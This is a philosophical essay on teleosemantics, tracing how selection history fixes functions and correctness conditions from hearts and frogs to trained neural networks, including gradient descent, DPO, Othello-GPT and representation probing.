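A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Doctors find the noise useful, but hearts are for pumping. In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that an effect is a thing's function if it helps explain why the thing is there. Animals whose hearts pumped well left more offspring, so hearts exist today partly because earlier hearts pumped. The thumping did not help animals leave more offspring. A trait's selected function is an effect that led natural selection, learning or training to keep or copy the trait, so pumping is the heart's selected function.

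A history of selection can give a standard of correctness even to things that have no stake in their own survival. A language model may lose nothing by getting a date wrong, but its answer could still be an error if training kept the part of the network that produced it because that part got dates right. This assumes that adjusting weights in training is a kind of selection, which needs a separate defence.

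### How a heart can fail at pumping

Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, gives a definition meant to cover organs, habits, words and tools alike. Roughly, an item has the function of doing F if it meets either of two conditions:

- It is a copy of earlier items that did F, and it exists partly because they did.
- It comes from a device that had the function of bringing about F, and that normally does so by making items of this sort.

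Hearts meet the first condition, and the second covers things without ancestors. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, gives the example of a chameleon on a branch that turns a shade of brown no chameleon has been before. The colour has the function of matching the branch because selection shaped the camouflage system to match whatever is behind the animal. Most sentences and many thoughts are also new, so a theory of meaning needs these derived functions. In *A Bet With Peacocke*, Millikan remarks that many people are surprised that evolutionary history can give a function to something entirely new.

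Neander (1991) defends a narrower version for physiology. She defines an organ's function as whatever organs of its type did that helped the animal's ancestors pass on their genes and so caused selection to favour the genes for the organ.

Now take a patient whose diseased heart can't pump. The definition applies to it as follows:

1. Ancestral hearts pumped blood, and this helped the animals that had them to reproduce.
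2. Their descendants inherited the genes for such hearts, and those genes built the patient's heart.
3. The patient's heart is therefore there partly because earlier hearts pumped, so its function is to pump.
4. The disease takes away its ability to pump, but doesn't change the history in the first three steps. The heart keeps its function and fails to perform it.

A disposition can't set the standard for the heart, just as it couldn't for the calculator, because a heart that lost the ability to pump blood would also lose that function. Robert Cummins's account, on which a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of a larger system, has this consequence. Millikan points out that on Cummins's account clouds arguably have the function of making rain, because that is what they contribute to the water cycle. But clouds have no purpose, and a cloud that passes without raining hasn't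 failed at anything. She contrasts clouds with a defective can opener that won't open a can no matter how hard someone forces it. Its function is still to open cans, which is why people call it a can opener.

Similar reasoning applies to the printing calculator that gives 5 for 57 + 68. If the firm kept making the model because earlier calculators gave correct sums, then giving sums is its function, and the calculators are malfunctioning even if a whole production run prints 5. If the first run has the fault, there are no successful ancestors, and Millikan has to appeal to the manufacturer's intention to make an adding machine. Baker would agree with her about the calculator, but Millikan thinks the intention itself has a selected function, so she doesn't have to leave it unexplained.

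Paul Sheldon Davies has argued that selected functions can't allow for malfunction. A heart gets its function by belonging to a kind. If belonging to that kind requires the ability that selection favoured, an organ that can't pump isn't a heart and has no function to fail at. Sullivan-Bissett (2016) replies in *Malfunction defended* with two historical conditions for belonging to a functional kind, which a broken trait can still meet. Some reply along these lines seems right, because biologists classify organs partly by descent, and a diseased heart descends from working hearts as much as a healthy one does.

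A trait can also lose a function over time. Penguins' ancestors used their forelimbs to fly, but nobody thinks a penguin's flippers are defective because it can't fly. Paul Griffiths and Peter Godfrey-Smith therefore count only recent selection when assigning functions. Selection often still maintains an old trait by removing harmful mutations as they arise. If a trait stops varying for a time, selection cannot act on it, and Peter Schwartz suggests that the trait then keeps its function as long as it is still useful.

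Natural selection of genes is too slow to explain a desire for a new phone. Most teleosemantic theorists therefore also allow selection through learning, where an animal repeats what brought a reward, or through culture, where people copy a practice that worked. Justin Garson broadens the notion further to include the brain keeping some connections and losing others, even though the surviving connections are not copied.

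### Five rules for one frog

The heart has a function, but its beats aren't about anything. Teleosemantics therefore needs a further rule that derives a state's correctness condition, the condition under which it is true, from the functions of the state or of the systems that make and use it. Philosophers usually test these rules on a frog that darts out its tongue at small, dark, moving things, most of which are insects. The frog's visual system produces an inner state that triggers the snap, and each rule specifies what that state represents.

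According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske held that a state indicates a condition only if, given normal background circumstances, the condition is certain to hold whenever the state occurs. Indication therefore can't be mistaken. To allow for error, Dretske proposed that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating, since a state can fail to perform its function.

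Dretske saw a difficulty in some marine bacteria that contain tiny magnets, which line up with the earth's field and steer them down towards the oxygen-free mud where they thrive. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to their deaths. The bacteria seem to have made a mistake if the magnets have the function of indicating oxygen-free water, but not if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. In 1986 Dretske answered that a state has a determinate content only in a creature that can learn any number of new ways to detect the same thing. Learning then gives the state the function of indicating the thing itself, because there is no fixed list of signs that it could be indicating instead. Critics dispute whether this works, and it seems to deny content to inborn perception. Dretske later dropped learning as a general requirement for content, but still held that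 the kind of content that explains behaviour has to come from learning.

Millikan's rule bases a signal's content on how its consumer, the system that responds to it, uses it. In the frog, the visual system produces the signal and the mechanism that throws out the tongue consumes it. To find the content, one first identifies what the consumer did in the past that led selection to preserve it, which was to feed frogs. One then identifies what the signals had to correspond to for it to do this in the normal way. This was food at that place and time, so the state means something like "frog food there, now".

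Millikan's theory doesn't require the frog's signal to be a reliable sign of food. Critics such as Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin object that a correlation never amounts to truth, even with a function added. Smoke goes with fire, but smoke without a fire isn't false. Mann and Pain (2021) reply in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content* that Millikan's theory doesn't start from correlations. Selection shaped the frog's visual system and tongue to work together, and that is why the signal is supposed to match something in the world. When a passing shadow sets off the signal, the signal is false. If the visual system misfires just as a fly goes by, the signal is true by accident, and the system has malfunctioned without misrepresenting anything.

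Another worry is that Millikan's rule makes contents too specific. A fly that carries a disease, or one with a crow beside it, doesn't benefit a frog, so perhaps the frog's state means "healthy food with no crow nearby". Millikan answers that the state could mean this only if the frog's visual system were sensitive to something that carried information about disease and crows, which it isn't.

Under Papineau's rule, if a consumer whose purpose is to achieve an end E responds to a state R with behaviour B, then R represents the condition C that ensures that B brings about E. In the frog, B is the snap, but there are several candidates for E, because selection favoured snapping that led to catching insects, swallowing them, digesting them and leaving offspring. Papineau chooses catching insects. If the frog catches an insect but its stomach doesn't work, the system that turns the head and throws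 out the tongue has still done its own job. That system's specific function is to catch flying insects, so the state represents a flying insect in a certain direction. The same rule covers animals with desires. If a thirsty monkey goes to a stream, E is getting water, and the monkey's belief is true if there is water in the stream.

Neander's later theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia describes, bases a signal's meaning on its causes, specifically on what selection favoured the producer for responding to. A frog's eyes and brain can't detect whether a thing is nutritious, so ancestral frogs can't have been selected for detecting it. They could respond to small, dark, moving things, and selection favoured this because such things were often food. The frog's signal therefore means that something small, dark and moving is there. The visual system also responds to patterns of light on the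 retina, but it does so as a means of responding to the things that reflect the light. A second clause in Neander's definition therefore excludes the light from the signal's content.

Nicholas Shea begins with task functions, which are outcomes that a system produces robustly, across a range of inputs and circumstances, and that natural selection, learning or the system's own survival has stabilised. States inside the system stand in useful relations to the world. They may correlate with things outside, or their arrangement may mirror the arrangement of those things, as a map does. The relations that explain how the system achieves its task function determine what those states represent. Shea also lets a designer's purposes supply the task function, so a claim that uses his theory may fail the clean-base test unless the source of the function is stated.

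Suppose an experimenter flicks a dark pellet past a healthy frog, and the frog snaps at it. The table shows what each rule implies about this case. The entries for Dretske and Shea are inferences from their general rules.

| Theory | What settles the content | What the frog's state means | Verdict on the pellet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske | What learning recruited the state to indicate | Probably nothing determinate by his 1986 rule, if the detector is inborn | Unclear |
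| Millikan | What the consumer needed in order to do its job in the normal way | Frog food is there | False |
| Papineau | What makes the resulting behaviour succeed | A flying insect is there | False |
| Neander | What selection favoured the producer for responding to | Something small, dark and moving is there | True |
| Shea | Which relations explain how the system achieves its task function | Probably that an insect or food is there | Probably false |

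A frog can still be wrong by Neander's standard. Frogs with certain kinds of brain damage snap at an experimenter's hand and even at their own limbs, which aren't small, dark specks. But her standard is much easier for a healthy frog to meet. She defends it by pointing to vision science, which explains how animals represent the surface features of things before anything deeper. Papineau thinks that we talk about representation in order to explain success, and catching a pellet isn't a success.

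A state's content may also depend on how many uses the state has. Paul Pietroski imagined creatures called kimu, whose only predators, the snorf, hunt in the valleys at dawn. A mutation makes some kimu detect red and like looking at it. They climb hills to see the sunrise, which keeps them away from the snorf, and the mutation spreads. Millikan's rule implies that the new state means "no snorf here", although a kimu might never have seen a snorf and would join a crowd of them to look at a red flag. Pietroski found this absurd. Papineau replies that it isn't absurd if the state does nothing except take kimu away from snorf. If the kimu also used it to find apples and avoid blood, then redness would be the condition that served all these purposes, and Papineau's own rule would imply that the state means "red", as Pietroski thought. It seems sensible to check how many uses a state has in a neural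 network too, since a state that feeds one output may have a very different content from one that many parts of the network use.

### An alarm that is usually wrong

The frog in the pellet case makes an occasional mistake, but the predator alarm that goes off at every rustle is wrong most of the time. Selection can still favour it, as in this example. Suppose that a predator is present on 10 of 1,000 occasions, and that an animal's alarm sounds on 90 per cent of the occasions with a predator and 10 per cent of those without. The alarm then catches 9 of the 10 predators but also sounds on 99 of the 990 safe occasions, so 99 of its 108 alarms, or about 92 per cent, are false.

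Suppose an animal loses 1 unit by running away and 100 by being captured, that running always works, and that staying near a predator always ends in capture. Over 1,000 occasions, an animal that runs at every alarm loses 108 units by running and 100 to the one predator the alarm missed, for a total of 208, or 0.208 per occasion. An animal that never runs is caught 10 times and loses 1,000 units, or 1 per occasion. An animal that runs on every occasion also loses 1 per occasion.

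A more selective alarm makes a useful comparison. Suppose it catches only half the predators but sounds on just 1 per cent of safe occasions:

| What the animal does | Share of alarms that are false | Occasions judged correctly | Cost per occasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never runs | No alarms | 99% | 1.000 |
| Runs at the selective alarm | 66% | 98.5% | 0.515 |
| Runs at the first alarm | 92% | 90% | 0.208 |

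The animal that always assumes it is safe is the most accurate here, but it does worst. Selection favours the alarm with the most errors because those errors do little harm. When the first alarm sounds, the chance of a predator rises from 1 per cent to 9 in 108, or about 8 per cent. An animal that runs loses 1 unit but saves 100 if there is a predator, so running is worthwhile whenever the chance of a predator is above 1 per cent.

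Papineau uses a case like this, without the figures, to explain why a functional norm isn't a statistical average. He supposes that most of the "eagle" calls of vervet monkeys are responses to clouds and aeroplanes. No monkey ever left more offspring because it looked up at a cloud. The calls spread because of the few occasions when there was an eagle, so their function is to warn of eagles. Sperm are a more extreme case, since nearly all of them die without fertilising an egg. If the norm were based on what usually happens, dying would be their function, and the nine true alarms in the example would be abnormal.

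The 92 per cent figure, however, depends on a theory of content. It holds only if the alarm means "predator", as it would under Millikan's or Papineau's rule. If the animal's ears can detect only a rustle in the grass, Neander's rule might make the inner state mean "rustle", and then nearly all of the same alarms could be true. Anyone who reports an error rate for a detector in an AI system likewise has to decide first what the detector is for, because the count of false alarms depends on that decision and can't settle it.

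Truth is also different from benefit. A thirsty monkey may set off for a stream that has dried up and find a pool on the way. The monkey gets water, but its belief was false, and Papineau says the belief didn't perform its function, which was to fit the monkey's behaviour to water in the stream. Beliefs that are useful because they are false are harder for him to explain. Suppose that most people overrate their social standing, and that this makes them more enterprising. Papineau says such a belief has two functions, to encourage the person and to guide action towards what she wants, and that only the second determines its content. If she enters a popularity contest to win money, she needs the belief to be true. This answer works, but it requires a reason for giving the second function priority other than that it yields the expected content.

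John Haugeland doubted that biology can make sense of an error that a whole species makes. He imagined birds that avoid yellow butterflies because most of the poisonous ones are yellow. Their yellow detector also responds to a rare pattern of red and green stripes, so they avoid some edible butterflies. Haugeland argued that we can't say the birds mistake the stripes for yellow, because this is how the detector works in every normal bird. His argument has some force against Neander's rule, but much less against Millikan's. If the consumer of the detector's state is a mechanism that keeps the bird from eating poison, the state means "poisonous", and every bird of the species is wrong about the striped butterflies.

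### The chance duplicate

If functions depend on history, one of two physically identical things can have a function that the other lacks. In a 1987 thought experiment, Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and the molecules there happen to form an exact replica of him. The replica, called Swampman, talks like Davidson and greets his friends, and nobody notices a difference. But Swampman's heart has no ancestors that pumped blood, and natural selection did not shape his brain. By Millikan's definition his heart has no function, and by the standard teleosemantic theories his thoughts are neither true nor false.

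Millikan accepts this. In her version, a duplicate of the reader appears in the next seat, and she says that when it scratches an itch, the scratching has no function. Her definition is meant to identify what functions turned out to be, not what people mean by "function". William Harvey knew that hearts were for pumping two centuries before Darwin, just as people knew water before anyone knew it was H₂O. In the actual world, she says, anything as complicated and well organised as a person has a history of selection, so this organisation is a reliable sign of function. But it isn't what makes something have a function, just as turning litmus paper red is a reliable sign of an acid but isn't what makes something an acid. Neander also denies that Swampman has functions or thoughts with content, though she thinks Millikan was wrong to give up on analysing the concept that biologists use.

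Papineau once accepted the same conclusion, but he now lets people keep the intuition that Swampman would think. He says teleosemantics is a claim about what representation is in the actual world, where there are no Swampmen. He accepts that if one ever turned up, the theory "would simply be false". Peter Schulte objects that if having thoughts just is having a certain history, a Swampman with thoughts isn't even possible. Papineau also asks what anyone would gain by dropping history from the definition. He points out that every watch has a designer, and that anyone who wants to understand how a watch works has to think about what its parts are for.

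Other philosophers still tie content to function but define function without reference to history. On Timothy Schroeder's theory, a thing has the function of doing whatever a regulatory system steers it towards doing, much as a thermostat steers a room towards a set temperature. On Bence Nanay's, a trait has the function of doing F if doing F would contribute to the organism's fitness. Swampman's heart would then have a function as soon as it appeared. Under Mossio and colleagues' definition, it would probably also have a function once it and the rest of his body had begun to maintain each other.

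Hundertmark (2023), in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, argues that theories such as Schroeder's and Nanay's either depend on history after all or make content far too easy to lose. Both theories rely on dispositions. Schroeder's requires the visual system to be disposed to correct a representation that doesn't match the world. Nanay's requires some part of the brain to be disposed to raise the animal's fitness when the representation carries the right information. Whether a brain has these dispositions depends on which circumstances one considers, and Hundertmark sees two options.

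The first option is to consider the animal's actual body and surroundings. On this option, a person in a pitch-dark room has no disposition to correct her visual states, because no light reaches her eyes. Schroeder's theory would then imply that any visual hallucination she has there lacks content, yet it is plainly a hallucination of something. Nanay's theory has similar trouble with an animal in a sheltered breeding programme, where nothing it does affects how many offspring it leaves. The animal would have none of the representations that are supposed to distinguish actions from mere movements, although it obviously still acts.

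The second option appeals to standard conditions. A sugar cube wrapped in cling film is still soluble, because standard conditions for dissolving don't include cling film. Likewise, a person in the dark still has a visual system that would correct its states if there were light and her eyes were healthy and properly connected. But something has to make light and healthy eyes standard conditions and darkness an interference. Hundertmark thinks the most plausible answer is that the system works as designed under these conditions, and that biological design is a matter of past selection.

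The second half of his argument is less secure, as he partly admits. A defender could look for standard conditions that don't mention design, such as those in which the animal can stay alive. Hundertmark replies that the defender must specify these conditions, and the jammed calculator showed how hard this is, since anyone can write a list of conditions that includes the jam. He thinks the defender's best option is to let functions depend on what traits of a type generally do, as Gualtiero Piccinini proposes. On this view, a diseased heart has the function of pumping because other hearts pump. But it is hard to see which type Swampman's heart belongs to if ancestry doesn't count.

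In *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski suggests that the dispute is partly about the word "optimised". On his version of teleosemantics, a thing means what it has been optimised to reflect. A thing is historically optimised if some process, such as evolution, shaped it, and structurally optimised if assuming that it is good at some task predicts its features well, wherever it came from. For example, the aim of winning explains a grandmaster's moves well. Swampman's thoughts are structurally optimised to match the world, and Demski is comfortable saying that they have meaning.

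Demski accepts an awkward consequence of the structural view. Gas molecules bounce through so many arrangements that somewhere in the universe they will briefly spell out "1+1=2", and on this view that would mean something. The hypothesis of a meaningful message predicts gas in general very badly, but Demski doubts that this rules the case out, because the hypothesis predicts that particular patch of gas at that moment very well. James Diacoumis, who raised the Swampman objection with him, would require a producer and a consumer that play the right roles, which Swampman has and the gas doesn't. Demski calls the choice between history and structure a "take-your-pick situation" and says that his discussion is too loose to support firm conclusions.

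The structural view has a further problem as a way to set a standard of correctness. The hypothesis that the jammed calculator is good at showing last digits predicts its outputs better than the hypothesis that it is good at adding, but the first hypothesis makes 5 the right answer. Demski could reply that the calculator has gears for carrying the one, which a machine for showing last digits wouldn't need. That is a fair reply for a calculator that someone can take apart and understand, but it would be weaker for a network in which nobody can tell which parts would be unnecessary.

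### Copied and random networks

Millikan doesn't discuss neural networks, but her definition applies to them. Suppose that training has given a network the function of recognising tumours in scans, and a hospital copies its weights to a hundred computers. Each copy exists because of what the original did, so it has the function even before it processes a scan. If a disk error scrambles one copy so that it labels every scan healthy, that copy still has the function and is failing to perform it. Someone who looked only at the scrambled copy's dispositions would find that it reliably labels scans healthy, but nothing that makes this a failure.

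If a program filled a file with random numbers and happened to produce the same weights as the hospital's network, the two networks would give the same answer to every scan, but on Millikan's account only the hospital's network could be in error. For a network with a hundred billion 16-bit weights, the odds against such a match are 2 to the power of 1.6 trillion to one, so large chance duplicates are as unlikely as Swampman. But a network with five 4-bit weights has only 2²⁰ possible settings, or about a million, and a laptop could produce the right one by chance in seconds. So Papineau can no longer say that chance duplicates don't exist, though he could reasonably say that a network with five weights doesn't represent anything.

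Selection can begin as soon as somebody keeps a random network for what it does. Suppose an engineer generates a million random settings for a network, tests them, and deletes all but the one that best turns on a fan when a room is damp. The survivor is there because it responded to damp. On Garson's view, this is enough to give it a function, because selection can work by keeping things without copying them. Millikan's first condition requires copying, so under that condition the function would arrive only with the survivor's first copy. Her second condition might give the survivor a function earlier, derived from the engineer's purpose in running the search.

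On a historical account, nobody can find out what counts as an error for a network just by examining its weights or testing its outputs. Critics of teleosemantics object that this makes content unknowable, because the history of most animals' brains is lost. This objection is weaker for AI systems whose developers keep the training data, the reward function and earlier versions of the weights. But without these records, nobody can tell from a network's outputs whether it is a trained model, a damaged copy or a file of random numbers that happens to behave the same way, and by Millikan's definition these can have different standards of correctness or none.

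## Applying selection history to trained neural networks

A network's training history can determine what counts as an error for it only if training is a kind of selection, or something close to it. Natural selection acts on a population of competitors, whereas gradient descent adjusts the weights of a single network that has no competitors.

### Is gradient descent selection?

A network with a single weight, w, is enough to show how gradient descent works. Suppose the network multiplies its input by w, and its only training example pairs the input 2 with the output 6. The best value of w is 3. If the loss is the squared error, (2w − 6)², it is 16 when w = 1. The training program calculates the slope of the loss, 4(2w − 6), which is −16 at this point, and moves w a small step against the slope. If the step is 0.05 times the slope, w rises to 1.8 and the loss falls to 5.76. The next step takes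 w to 2.28, and later steps bring it closer to 3.

The program never tried out 1.8 before adopting it, whereas a mutation has to arise and have effects before selection can favour it. The final value isn't a copy of 1.8 either, so it doesn't meet Millikan's first condition for having a function. Gradient descent is more like filing a single key until it fits than selecting a key by trying several from a box until one turns.

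The case for counting it as selection is that w stays near 3 because of the effects of having that value, much as hearts exist because earlier hearts pumped. The program would keep changing the weight at any value other than 3, where the output matches the example and the slope is zero. As Butlin explains in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), Shea holds that natural selection and learning from feedback can both stabilise a feature because of its effects, and that either process gives the feature the function of producing those effects. Dretske also thought that learning could give a feature a function. Garson's account fits gradient descent less neatly, because it requires a population of things that differ in how long they last, such as the connections in a brain. In most training runs every weight lasts and only its value changes.

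Something can persist because of an effect without having that effect as its function. Butlin repeats an old counterexample from Christopher Boorse, in which a leak in a gas hose persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it, yet nobody thinks poisoning people is the leak's function. Shea avoids the problem by listing the processes that give rise to functions instead of giving a general formula, and the process that sustains the leak isn't one of them. Butlin accepts that the analogy between learning and natural selection is imperfect, but thinks the shared structure is what matters. In both, an environment supplies inputs, a population or system responds, and feedback on the responses determines which features survive.

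Some features of a network survive training without having done anything. A weight that makes no difference to the loss always has a gradient of zero, so it may keep its random initial value. A feature should therefore count as having the function of producing some effect only if training would have changed the feature had it not produced that effect. An engineer with the training program and data can check this by altering the feature, resuming training and seeing whether the feature comes back.

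With this restriction, it seems reasonable to say that gradient descent confers functions, even if one prefers not to call it selection. Developers also select in the ordinary sense when they train several versions of a model, keep the best one and copy it to thousands of machines.

### Functions and goals

A heart has a function but doesn't pursue a goal. Butlin asks what kind of training could give a whole system a goal, and begins with Dretske's theory of action. On that theory, a bird's pecking at red pellets counts as an action if the bird has a visual state that correlates with red pellets and has learned to peck when in that state partly because of the correlation. Butlin objects that AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, meets the same conditions but doesn't seem to pursue a goal. Some pattern of activity in AlexNet correlates with pictures of pandas, and training connected that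 pattern to the label "panda" because of the correlation.

AlexNet was trained by supervised learning, in which the training program supplies the right label for each picture. The label AlexNet produced had no effect on which picture came next. In reinforcement learning, the program supplies only a reward, and each action changes the situation the system faces next. The system can therefore learn to take an action that brings no immediate reward but makes one available later.

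Q-learning, one of the methods Butlin describes, shows how. The program keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward that will follow if the system performs act a in situation s. After each act it moves the estimate towards

R + γQ(s′, a′),

where R is the reward just received, Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best act in the new situation, and γ is a number that discounts later rewards. Suppose a robot can take 1 point from a shelf, or open a door for no points and find 10 points behind it. All estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and each update closes half the gap. The first time the robot goes through the door, the estimate for taking the 10 points rises to 5, but the estimate for opening the door stays at 0. The second time, opening the door leads to a situation with an estimate of 5, so the estimate for opening it moves halfway from 0 to 4.5, which is 2.25. The estimate for the shelf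 can't rise above 1, so the robot now favours the door.

Butlin holds that a system has goals only if it acquired its behaviour through a process that is sensitive to this kind of instrumental value. On this view, a language model that has only been pre-trained has no goals. The next piece of text in pre-training is the same whatever the model predicts, so the model can't learn to choose a token for the sake of what it can write later. A network trained by supervised learning to copy the robot's choices wouldn't have goals either, even if it behaved exactly like the robot. But a network that acquired a goal in training keeps it after its developers fix the weights, because its behaviour still results from that training. Kenton and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about fixed policies because they ask whether the system would adapt now.

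Oddly, Butlin's view seems to imply that reinforcement learning from human feedback could give a model goals but direct preference optimisation couldn't, although both aim at the same preferences. In the first method, the model writes an answer token by token and receives a reward for the whole answer, so an early token can gain credit for what it leads to. In the second, the model learns from pairs of finished answers, and its outputs during tuning don't affect its inputs. Butlin might accept this difference, since he accepts a similar result for the copy of the robot. Developers now also use reinforcement learning to train models on long, multi-step tasks, and the case that these models have goals is stronger than it was for the ones he discussed in 2022.

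A system can make errors without having goals. If AlexNet labels a panda as a bus, it fails to perform the function that training gave it. Goals add a standard for acts within a longer sequence, so opening a door can be the right move even though that act brings no reward itself.

### From text to the world

Even if training gives a language model functions, those functions may concern only text. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated this worry in 2020 with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers one of the speakers. Its replies may be convincing, but it has no way to connect the signal "coconut" with coconuts.

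Coelho Mollo and Millière think that a language model can make such connections. In the 2025 text of *The Vector Grounding Problem*, which a journal published in 2026, they set two conditions for a model's internal state to be about something in the world:

- The state carries information about that thing, through some chain of causes, and the system uses the information. This is the causal-informational condition.
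- Evolution, learning or training kept the state because it carried that information. This is the historical condition.

They consider the first condition the easier one. People who write about coconuts have usually seen some, or have learned about them from others who have, so the patterns in their writing carry information about coconuts. Word order also often follows the order of events, as in "Veni, vidi, vici". Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, is less confident, because people often write about things that are absent, fictional or long past. The word "coconut" is therefore a poor sign that a coconut is nearby. It could still carry information about what coconuts are like, which is closer to what a model needs to answer questions about them.

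The historical condition is harder to meet, because pre-training rewards a model only for predicting text. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply by distinguishing a model's proximate function, which is to predict the next token, from ultimate functions that it may perform by predicting tokens, such as describing the world accurately. Similarly, heart muscle has the function of contracting, and it circulates blood by contracting. Whether a model has any ultimate function depends on what its training favoured, and Coelho Mollo and Millière give separate arguments for preference tuning and for pre-training.

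### What preference tuning adds

The argument from preference tuning relies on imaginary judges who reward only truth. Coelho Mollo and Millière reason that tuning a model on these judges' rankings keeps the internal states that help it give true answers, and so gives those states a function that concerns the world.

Their example uses direct preference optimisation, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. For each pair, let A be the preferred answer and B the rejected one. Let p be the probability that the model now gives to an answer, and p₀ the probability it gave before tuning. The loss is

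loss = −log σ(bm), where m = log[p(A)/p₀(A)] − log[p(B)/p₀(B)].

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The log-ratio margin, m, measures how far tuning has shifted the model towards A and away from B. The number b controls how strongly the method holds the model to its earlier behaviour. Differentiating the loss shows that each pair pushes on the weights with a strength proportional to

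σ(−bm) = 1/(1 + exp(bm)).

Before tuning, p and p₀ are equal, so the margin m is 0 and the pair has a weight of 0.5. With b = 0.1, the weight falls to 1/(1 + e²), or 0.119, once the margin reaches 20, which is less than a quarter of its starting value. If the model had moved the wrong way, to a margin of −20, the weight would be 0.881. Small changes to each token's probability can produce a margin of 20. If A is 200 tokens long, the model reaches it by raising the probability of each token in A by about 10.5 per cent while leaving B's probability unchanged.

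Tuning is a process of negative feedback, because the pressure fades as the model comes to satisfy the preference, just as a heater's output falls as the room warms. After deployment, the weights are fixed, nobody supplies pairs of answers and no program computes m, so this error signal no longer exists. On a historical account, a heart keeps its function in an animal too old to breed. The model can likewise still be in error, because its standard comes from what the tuning stabilised.

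Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that a model may sometimes invent facts and still have states that training kept for tracking the facts. But the formula includes only which answer somebody preferred, not whether it was true, so the argument depends on the judges being sensitive to truth. The judges also consider helpfulness and harmlessness. Coelho Mollo and Millière think these norms involve the world too, because whether advice helps someone depends on more than its wording.

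In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), Grindrod finds it odd that tuning, a "relatively marginal procedure", should make the difference between having meaning and lacking it, since pre-training produces most of what makes language models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière quote this passage and reply that being impressive and having meaning are separate matters, since quite simple animals have states with content and a system could produce impressive outputs without having such states.

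This answers the objection as Grindrod puts it, but a related difficulty remains. Many of the states that help a tuned model tell the truth must already have existed after pre-training, and tuning may hardly have changed them, so it is unclear whether tuning selected them or just left them alone. If recent selection is what counts, as Griffiths and Godfrey-Smith hold for biological traits, a state that tuning preserved could have the function of tracking the world, provided that tuning would have altered it if it had led to false answers. Tuning would not have done so if no pair of answers ever depended on the state. Knowing that developers tuned a model for accuracy therefore isn't enough to show that a particular state has the function of tracking the facts.

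### A board inside a network

Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue that pre-training alone can sometimes produce functions that concern the world. There are far more ways to describe situations than there are situations. Thousands of reports of a football match may use different words, but a model that keeps track of the score can use it to predict the next words in all of them. Memorising every report would take many more weights. Training a model to predict text therefore favours tracking the situations the text describes, at least when this takes fewer weights than memorising the text.

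Their main evidence comes from Othello-GPT, a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained solely to predict moves in written records of the board game Othello. Nobody gave it the rules or a picture of the board. Each move in Othello must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change sides. The legal moves therefore depend on who holds each square, which the records don't include.

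Researchers tested whether the network represents the state of the squares by using a probe, a small separate program that learns to predict some fact from a network's internal activity. Li and colleagues found that this activity encodes the current position. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found directions in the activity, meaning fixed patterns of change across many artificial neurons, that correspond to a square being "mine", "yours" or "empty" for the player about to move.

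Nanda and colleagues also altered the network's internal activity, for example by changing a square from "yours" to "mine". Suppose three squares in a row are mine, yours and empty. I can legally play on the empty square because this traps your disc. If the middle square is changed to mine, the move no longer traps anything along that row, so it is illegal unless it traps discs along another line. After such changes, the network's predictions shifted to fit the altered board, although its input, the record of moves, was the same.

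The probe shows only that the activity carries information about the board, not that the network uses it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) cites probing as strong evidence that language models' states carry information about the world, but carrying information is only one part of what teleosemantics requires. The intervention shows that the rest of the network uses the activity to predict moves. To show that the activity's function is to track the board, we also need to explain why training kept it. The explanation here is convincing, because Othello-GPT can't reliably predict legal moves without information about who holds which squares, and training penalised bad predictions. A more direct test would be to damage the board-tracking activity partway through training and see whether further training restored it.

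Even if the network's function is to track the position, it's less clear that this connects the network to anything outside the records. The rules and the list of moves completely determine the position. If a program had generated the games, there would have been no wooden board for the network's states to be about. If a player had put a disc on one square but a scribe had recorded another, training would have favoured the position the record implied. Othello-GPT is good evidence that predicting text can give a network the function of tracking something other than which words go together, but weaker evidence that the network's states are about physical things.

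Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that games are special because they have fixed rules and a limited set of pieces and positions. In a blog post after publication, they say they make the argument from pre-training "more tentatively" than the argument from tuning. The 2025 text also suggests that examples in a prompt might select among patterns of activity while the model is answering, giving those patterns functions without changing the weights. This stretches the idea of selection further, because a pattern selected this way needn't last beyond the conversation.

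### Maps that a network has to use

Researchers have found similar correspondences between larger models and the world. Williams discusses work by Mostafa Abdou and colleagues, who found modest but statistically significant correspondences between the activity that colour words produce in a language model and the similarities between the colours themselves. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that probes could recover the dates of events and the locations of landmarks from activity in the Llama-2 models.

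But Williams warns that correspondences of this kind are easy to find. The distances between points in a frog's neural activity might by chance match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy, and we would learn nothing about the frog from the match. A correspondence can help determine what a state represents only if the system exploits it. In Williams's account, which draws on Shea, this requires that the system's processing be sensitive to the internal structure and that the system's success depend on how well that structure matches the thing outside.

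Jack Merullo and colleagues provide evidence of the first. They found that when a language model answers a question about Poland's capital, it adds a particular vector, a list of numbers, to its internal activity as it goes from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector while the model was processing "China" produced "Beijing", and adding it for "Somalia" produced "Mogadishu". The intervention often raised the right city's rank without making it the final answer, and in 37 per cent of cases it had no effect. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported a related result for the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". When the researchers replaced its internal features for Texas with those for California, it answered "Sacramento".

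These experiments show that the models use internal structures that match the world, but the same structures may also match the statistics of text. Warsaw is the capital of Poland, and "Warsaw" is also the word that usually follows "the capital of Poland is". Williams separates these two facts with a hypothetical case in which Poland moves its capital to Kraków but hardly anyone hears about it. A model still answers "Warsaw", which is wrong if its task is to name the capital but right if its task is to predict the most likely next word, because most people would still write "Warsaw".

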